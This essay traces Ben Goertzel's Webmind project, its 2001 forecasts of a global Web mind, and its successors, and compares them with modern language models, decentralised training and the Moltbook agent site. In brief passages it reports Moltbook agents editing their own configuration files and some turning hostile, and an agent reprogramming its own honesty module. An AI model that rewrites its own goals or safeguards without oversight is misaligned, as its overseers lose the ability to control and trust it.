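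His earlier dates also give little reason for confidence. A blog post, *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), cites an old promise that a prototype would be on public view in mid-1997. The bankruptcy notice gives mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date for the AI Engine, while Goertzel's essay of the same month gives late 2002 at the earliest.

### The objections of April 2001

At the end of that essay, Goertzel listed and answered the complaints he heard most often. He conceded that the number of parameters was "a bit of a worry", but said the team had tuned several modules separately and found that settings which suited a module on its own were usually at least acceptable when it worked with the rest. The team could start from those values and adjust. This is a sensible method, but it needs a system fast enough to experiment on. Version 0.5 was too slow, so the critics were right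 about the program that existed.

They were right about hardware too. Goertzel said that this complaint scared him a little, and he hoped to address it with a supercomputer for conversation and with Webworld's idle PCs. But Webworld could handle only non-urgent work, so it would not have sped up the program's answers to its teachers. Faster machines might not have been enough, though. The same money now buys far more than several hundred times as much computing power as it did then, but none of Goertzel's later systems has become a human-level mind.

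Other critics thought the AI Engine was too symbolic, relying too much on explicit concepts and logic. They wanted something closer to a neural network, which spreads its knowledge over many simple units. Goertzel replied that the AI Engine already had such a part. Its procedures could be networks of true-or-false operators, which strengthened their connections through use and evolved by mutation and selection. He saw little difference between these and an evolving neural network, and concluded that his system could do anything a less symbolic one could.

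That may be true of what the two kinds of system can represent, but the critics were asking what his system could learn in a reasonable time. Language was Webmind's best test of this, and the program failed to learn from text, so the team fell back on hand-written rules. This somewhat supports the critics, although a neural network on the company's machines might have failed too.

Specialists made the opposite complaint, that the engine's general methods would always do worse than dedicated techniques for grammar or causal reasoning. Goertzel feared that more specialised parts would make the system brittle, and he wanted it to learn what "time" and "cause" meant from experience. Baby Webmind never started its education, so the company's record can't settle this dispute or the one over whether text and numbers were a rich enough world for a mind.

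### Reception

The press took more interest in the company than reviewers later took in the book. Petzinger wrote a column about the company, and the New York Times published an article. Rogers repeated the company's slogan, a "World Wide Brain". He was careful to present the technology's powers as claims, but he also wrote that Webmind could prove "invaluable" to financial institutions.

*Creating Internet Intelligence* drew few reviews. The most substantial, by Reschke, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* more than three years after the book came out. He found the book inspiring, well written and easy for newcomers to follow, though parts of it seemed "just stuck" together. He thought its only real weakness was that it hardly discusses evolution. Goertzel wanted agents to combine their abilities and even to merge software "brains", and Reschke wanted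 to know what would happen when they did. He suggested that Goertzel could have used Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack's simulations of how separate organisms can join into one.

This gap is more serious than Reschke makes it sound. The step from many AI programs to a single Web mind was the weakest in Goertzel's argument, which lacked a theory of how competing agents come to form a larger unit. Reschke did not assess whether the AI Engine worked, and neither did the global-brain researchers who credited Goertzel with one of the first concrete proposals for making the Internet intelligent.

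Later readers were harsher. The 2008 blog post said that Webmind's promises "never came close to being realized" and asked what people could learn from Goertzel's hubris. By January 2010, Goertzel was director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. That month, the computer scientist Wei Dai brought up the bankruptcy essay in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Advice for AI makers* (2010) on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. Dai joked that Goertzel must have caused the stock market crash. His reasoning was that if finishing the program would have killed everyone, people could only be alive to discuss it in worlds where something, in this case the crash, had stopped Goertzel.

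The serious point of the joke was that Dai could not see why an institute that worried about dangerous AI had hired someone who kept trying to build it. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel each considered the other "mostly harmless". Another commenter asked whether this meant that Goertzel thought sanely about the risks or that he seemed unable to succeed. Yudkowsky replied that it was the latter, "wholly perceived impotence".

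### Novamente and OpenCog

After the money ran out, a few dozen of the Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the AI Engine without pay. By June Goertzel was seeking investors for a firm that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins, as he explained in *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), a message to an online mailing list. The main successor was Novamente, which he and Pennachin started with other Webmind veterans in 2001. The name means "again" in Portuguese and, split into two words, "new mind".

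Novamente kept Webmind's network of nodes and links, its way of allocating attention by importance, and its mixture of logic with evolutionary learning. It replaced most of the Java with C++, and the reasoning system, which owed much to Pei Wang, with one based on probability theory. The plan to spread across the world's idle PCs was no longer central. The company supported itself largely through contract work, and its best-known demonstration was a set of animated dogs in virtual worlds that learned simple tricks from their owners. Yudkowsky took the goal seriously enough to write in 2005 that "we all die" if Novamente ever reached it.

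In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released much of the Novamente code as OpenCog, which anyone could use and add to. The design changed little. Researchers tried OpenCog on game characters, robots and biological data. It gave them shared tools but did not produce general intelligence.

Webmind also had an influence through a former employee, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind took little from the AI Engine's design and built its best-known systems on neural networks. Legg suggested the title "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to Goertzel for the collection that contains Yudkowsky's paper on levels of organisation. The book, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, appeared under that title in 2007, and the term replaced Goertzel's "real AI". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the same phrase in 1997, but it did not catch on then. Goertzel helped spread the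 term through an annual AGI research conference, which he has led since 2006.

### SingularityNET and Hyperon

Goertzel returned to the idea of a network of many AIs in 2017, when he founded SingularityNET. DEXTools' *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?* describes it as a marketplace where developers list AI services and buyers pay for them in a cryptocurrency. In 2024 SingularityNET merged with two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The marketplace resembles the part of the 2001 plan in which AI programs from different developers would rent out their intelligence over the Internet, but SingularityNET dropped the idea that one company's program would be at the centre. It has produced a working market, but buying a service from a list involves far less interaction than AIs would need to form one mind.

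The current version of the mind is OpenCog Hyperon. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, describe it as a mostly new system built on principles similar to those of the old one. So the team has again rewritten most of its software, as it did in 1999 and after 2001. Hyperon still stores knowledge in a network that logic, evolutionary learning and attention allocation work on. It adds its own programming language, MeTTa, and allows much more use of neural networks.

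SingularityNET and its partners unveiled the open-source Hyperon AGI Framework in November 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories*. In the ASI Alliance announcement, Goertzel said the knowledge network and the language now ran extremely fast and at large scale, but work remained. One reason for the speed is MORK, which the Hyperon forum describes as an engine that processes the network entirely in a computer's working memory. If these claims prove true in use, the team has fixed one of the two faults that stopped version 0.5.

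A full mind has still not been built. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 appeal for people and money to start another organisation, Goertzel says the infrastructure is at an early stage and his colleagues are still working to build a complete human-level design on top of it. He thought human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months but could easily take three or four years.

Goertzel's team does have OmegaClaw, a framework for agents that joins a large language model to Hyperon's memory and reasoning. The first agent, "Max Botnick", runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. Goertzel reports in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that it found an error in the mathematics of its own honesty module and reprogrammed itself to correct it. In the 2001 plan, an AI would start to improve itself only at the last step, after people had taught it software engineering. Max Botnick's repair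 is a small example of self-improvement, in one component of an agent that got much of its skill from a language model.

The other fault of version 0.5 has been harder to fix. After the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that adjusting dozens of AI components at once, when they are blindly thrown together into one agent, "becomes an intractable global optimization problem". In 2001 he expected to avoid this by tuning each module separately. He now proposes to start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measure them on a range of tests, and let them improve themselves in small steps under supervision.

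## Where the forecast meets the AI that was built

Webmind's engineers could not find good values for a few hundred settings. Engineers now let training set such values, including all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model that anyone can download. The success of this method settles several of the arguments Goertzel had with his critics in 2001.

### One network instead of many modules

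A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Its parameters, also called weights, determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the first stage of training. Computer chips take a batch of data, much of it from the Internet, adjust the weights slightly so that the model fits the batch better, share the adjustment with one another, and go on to the next batch. A calculation shows which way to move all the weights at once, so nobody has to try out combinations of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek v3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in about 235,000 updates.

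The AI Engine had about a hundred types of node and separate processes for reasoning and attention. A language model is mostly one kind of layer repeated many times, and it learns grammar from examples. So Goertzel was right to resist the specialists who told him that general methods would always work less well on grammar than techniques designed for it. But the critics who found his design too symbolic were also right, since the general method that worked was a neural network.

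Programs also turned out to learn more from text than many critics expected. The first large language models learned from text alone. Images and sound are still useful, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a technical summary of a 2025 model, lists images, audio and video among the training data, along with web documents and code.

All this supports Heylighen's view that the Net's data would matter more than the design of any one program. Companies built their models from what millions of people had already written. He was less right that intelligence needed constant exchange with a complex environment, since a language model gets most of its knowledge from a fixed collection of past writing. Later training adds human preferences and practice with tools, which is closer to what he had in mind. The developers then freeze the weights, and a copy of the model can run on a machine with no connection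 to the Net.

Goertzel now accepts that language models are useful, but he doesn't think they are enough. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he called them an "amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into the main thinking loop of an AGI. He said they were bad at tying their reasoning to observed reality and lacked several kinds of memory. He also objected that their weights are frozen after training. A network that keeps training on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid this by separating learning from use, whereas a brain does both at once.

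He also told Shapira that the models are derivative and "in a shallow way recombine what was fed into them". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark in the same debate that they can work out new physics theories.

His point about memory is stronger, and a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives it some support. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, points out that neither man defined the term. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Memory made a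 large difference, but adding it required only a modest change to a language model, not a new kind of mind with the language model as one of its parts.

Goertzel could answer that such additions soon add up. He pointed to an accidental leak of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as evidence of how much ordinary software surrounds the model. The Java version of the AI Engine was not much longer. Goertzel's OpenBGI appeal calls for reasoning machinery that can inspect its own intermediate steps. One reader replied that Claude Code already does this by writing a program, running it and checking the result, and that people also work things out on paper without a formal reasoning engine in their heads.

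### Why training stayed in data centres

Goertzel expected home computers to do the most demanding part of the AI's learning. The method that succeeded is badly suited to them, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each takes up 16 bits. One full update is then

100 × 10⁹ × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹² bits = 200 gigabytes

Sending this takes about 4.4 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second and 4 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second. If training took as many updates as DeepSeek v3's did, sending them all would take about 119 years over the home connection and 11 days over the data-centre link. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for DeepSeek v3 itself, assuming a more typical home upload speed and higher precision, and got 5,000 years.

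Webworld was better suited to the learning Goertzel had in mind than to training neural networks. A PC can test one small candidate program without data from the other PCs. The machines that train a neural network all change the same weights, so they have to keep exchanging updates.

Researchers have found ways for them to do this less often. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before sharing what it has learned, with only a small loss in quality. In the example above, that would cut 119 years to about three months. Other methods round the numbers to fewer bits or send only the largest changes. But the losses grow as more groups take part. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same result.

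The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the Internet. Its machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. By the end of 2025 it was among the largest runs of this kind, all of which had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's spare machines. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days, but such a model was several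 years behind the frontier.

The closest thing to Webworld is a later Prime Intellect project, INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines used a language model to generate attempts at problems, and the developers trained the model on the scored results. The attempts could come from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model, so the machines did not have to wait for one another. Goertzel's schema learning also depended on making many attempts and building on the best. If this kind of training keeps growing in importance, his idea of spreading the work across many machines may be used more than it has been so far.

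Large companies have reason to spread training across several sites because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by communities over the Internet. The distinction matters here because a company that uses twelve data centres still controls the model.

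Goertzel's 2001 plan centred on clusters of AI servers, which he expected to rent out their intelligence to other companies' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell access to their models in much the same way.

Goertzel still wants AI to be decentralised, but for a different reason. In the 1990s he thought only the Net had enough computing power for a mind. In the OpenBGI appeal, he argues that a single faction will almost certainly capture any AGI infrastructure it can. His main example is OpenAI, which in his view became an ordinary commercial company attached to a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth". This may be a good reason to want a decentralised AGI, but it doesn't make one more likely to come first. A network with far less computing power than its rivals would need a far more efficient design to beat them. Goertzel believes he has one. When Shapira asked whether he would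 double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway".

### A million agents and no mind

The global Web mind was supposed to arise from AI programs interacting with one another, and such programs now exist in large numbers. An AI agent is usually a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending messages or running code. Shared standards for agents include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers hand tasks to one another. Because language models can read English, they have less need for a formal language like Goertzel's KNOW.

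Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was close to a test of Goertzel's idea. Within weeks it had more than a million registered agents, some of which founded a lobster-themed religion. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, treated it as part of a wider change in which parts of the Internet were filling with "synthetic minds" that talk to one another. City AM's *AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?* compared the agents to ants, which build elaborate nests without anyone in charge, and suggested that the network might already be more complex than a human brain. Mayer-Kress had made much the same argument about people in the 1990s. Neither argument shows that a network thinks, because a large number of connected parts does not have to think.

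The site also had fewer active participants than it appeared to have. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed it for eight months in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and found that only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. Weekly activity peaked near 124,000 agents and then fell by more than 90%. They cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

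Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents influenced one another. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how similar the posts were. The average post soon changed little from day to day, but individual posts remained very different. Agents' posts did not become more like posts that had won approval, or more like those of the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents had no shared memory of who mattered. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". They studied only the site's first weeks, so they could have missed slower changes.

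Goertzel's test for a global Web mind was whether any part of the Net was best explained by reference to the whole. Moltbook agents fail this test because the best place to start explaining an agent's posts is its own configuration file, SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews research on the site and reports that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on this file and much less on how other agents respond. Some agents can edit their own files, and a few have drifted or turned hostile as a result, so the group might still come to shape its members through those edits.

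De Marzo and colleagues found regular patterns in the crowd. A ten-hour-old post, for instance, attracts new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. But Twitter shows nearly the same pattern, and the pattern isn't evidence of a mind in either case.

Moltbook may be an unfair test, since its agents had no common task. Other researchers expect more from organised groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent, whose skills complement one another. They might form something like a company, or trade in a market where prices combine what each agent knows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the argument to groups of AGIs that become superintelligent together. It says human organisations can outperform individuals because many people can work at once and because specialists can do things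 together that identical workers could not.

An automated company would be a better candidate for a metasystem transition than Moltbook, because its managers would supply the control mechanism that Turchin's definition requires. But it would be one mind among many on the Internet. Making a group clever can also conflict with making it one mind. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that groups of agents make discoveries because their members differ, and it warns that a cautious manager agent could suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone had developed it. It proposes letting some groups work without direct contact. That may be good for science, but it is the opposite of the intensive interaction that was supposed to turn the Net into a single mind.

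Goertzel still favours building many AIs. UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI is the future* summarises his current approach as an "ecology of specialists" that can negotiate their objectives. People still explain what happens on the wider Internet by pointing to particular companies, websites and programs, as they did in 2001.

### AI that helps to build AI

Goertzel's four steps to the Singularity required people to teach an AI programming before it could improve itself. Nobody had to teach language models programming separately, because their training data already included large amounts of code.

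AI has also started on the last step. In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI now helps the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own.

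Goertzel's argument for exponential growth also requires each improvement to speed up the next. The lab's faster launch schedule is weak evidence of that. The four Gemini 4 models that Google released in five weeks were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not four generations. AI could also be doing more of the work while the work gets harder, which would leave the overall pace about the same.

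Anthropic limited how much its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models help people who are trying to build leading language models. It did so because of "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", according to its June document on the models, quoted by Simon Willison (2026). The limits also hinder Anthropic's competitors, so they are weak evidence of how large this effect is.

Goertzel pictured a program that understood its own code and rewrote it. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which nobody can read and edit like a Java program. Language models help people write the software and prepare the data for training new models, so each round of improvement takes a new training run, with people involved throughout.

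Goertzel told Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029, though it could come in 2027 or slip to 2032. He expects a massive increase in capability 6 to 12 months after AGI arrives. He argues that an AGI could rewrite its software to use its existing hardware 10 to 100 times more efficiently, and that better chips would follow. He thinks the increase could happen faster, but that a sensible AGI would be careful about modifying itself. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI arrived with Astra, then by his estimate the increase should come between March and September 2027.

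### How the dated forecasts turned out

Around 2007, Goertzel gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, he answered that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT. He is partly right, since the funding did arrive late and his 2001 dates also depended on it. But a forecast that depends on people really trying is almost impossible to prove wrong, and most of the funding went into a design very different from his. The table scores the forecasts he made in April 2001.

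| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Webmind's first moderately intelligent conversations | 2002 | Missed. Its education never began. |
| First version of the AI Engine | April 2003 | Missed. The team moved on to Novamente. |
| A version competitive with humans overall | About 2005 | Missed. None of its successors has got there either. |
| Ability to rewrite its own source code | About 2005 | Missed. Language models now help people to build their successors. |
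| Intelligent Internet in three layers | 2006 | Missed. Companies later began renting out AI from data centres, but home computers do little of the training. |
| A version dramatically smarter than humans | Late 2000s | Missed. |
| Global Web mind | 2011 | Missed. The Net still fails his own test. |
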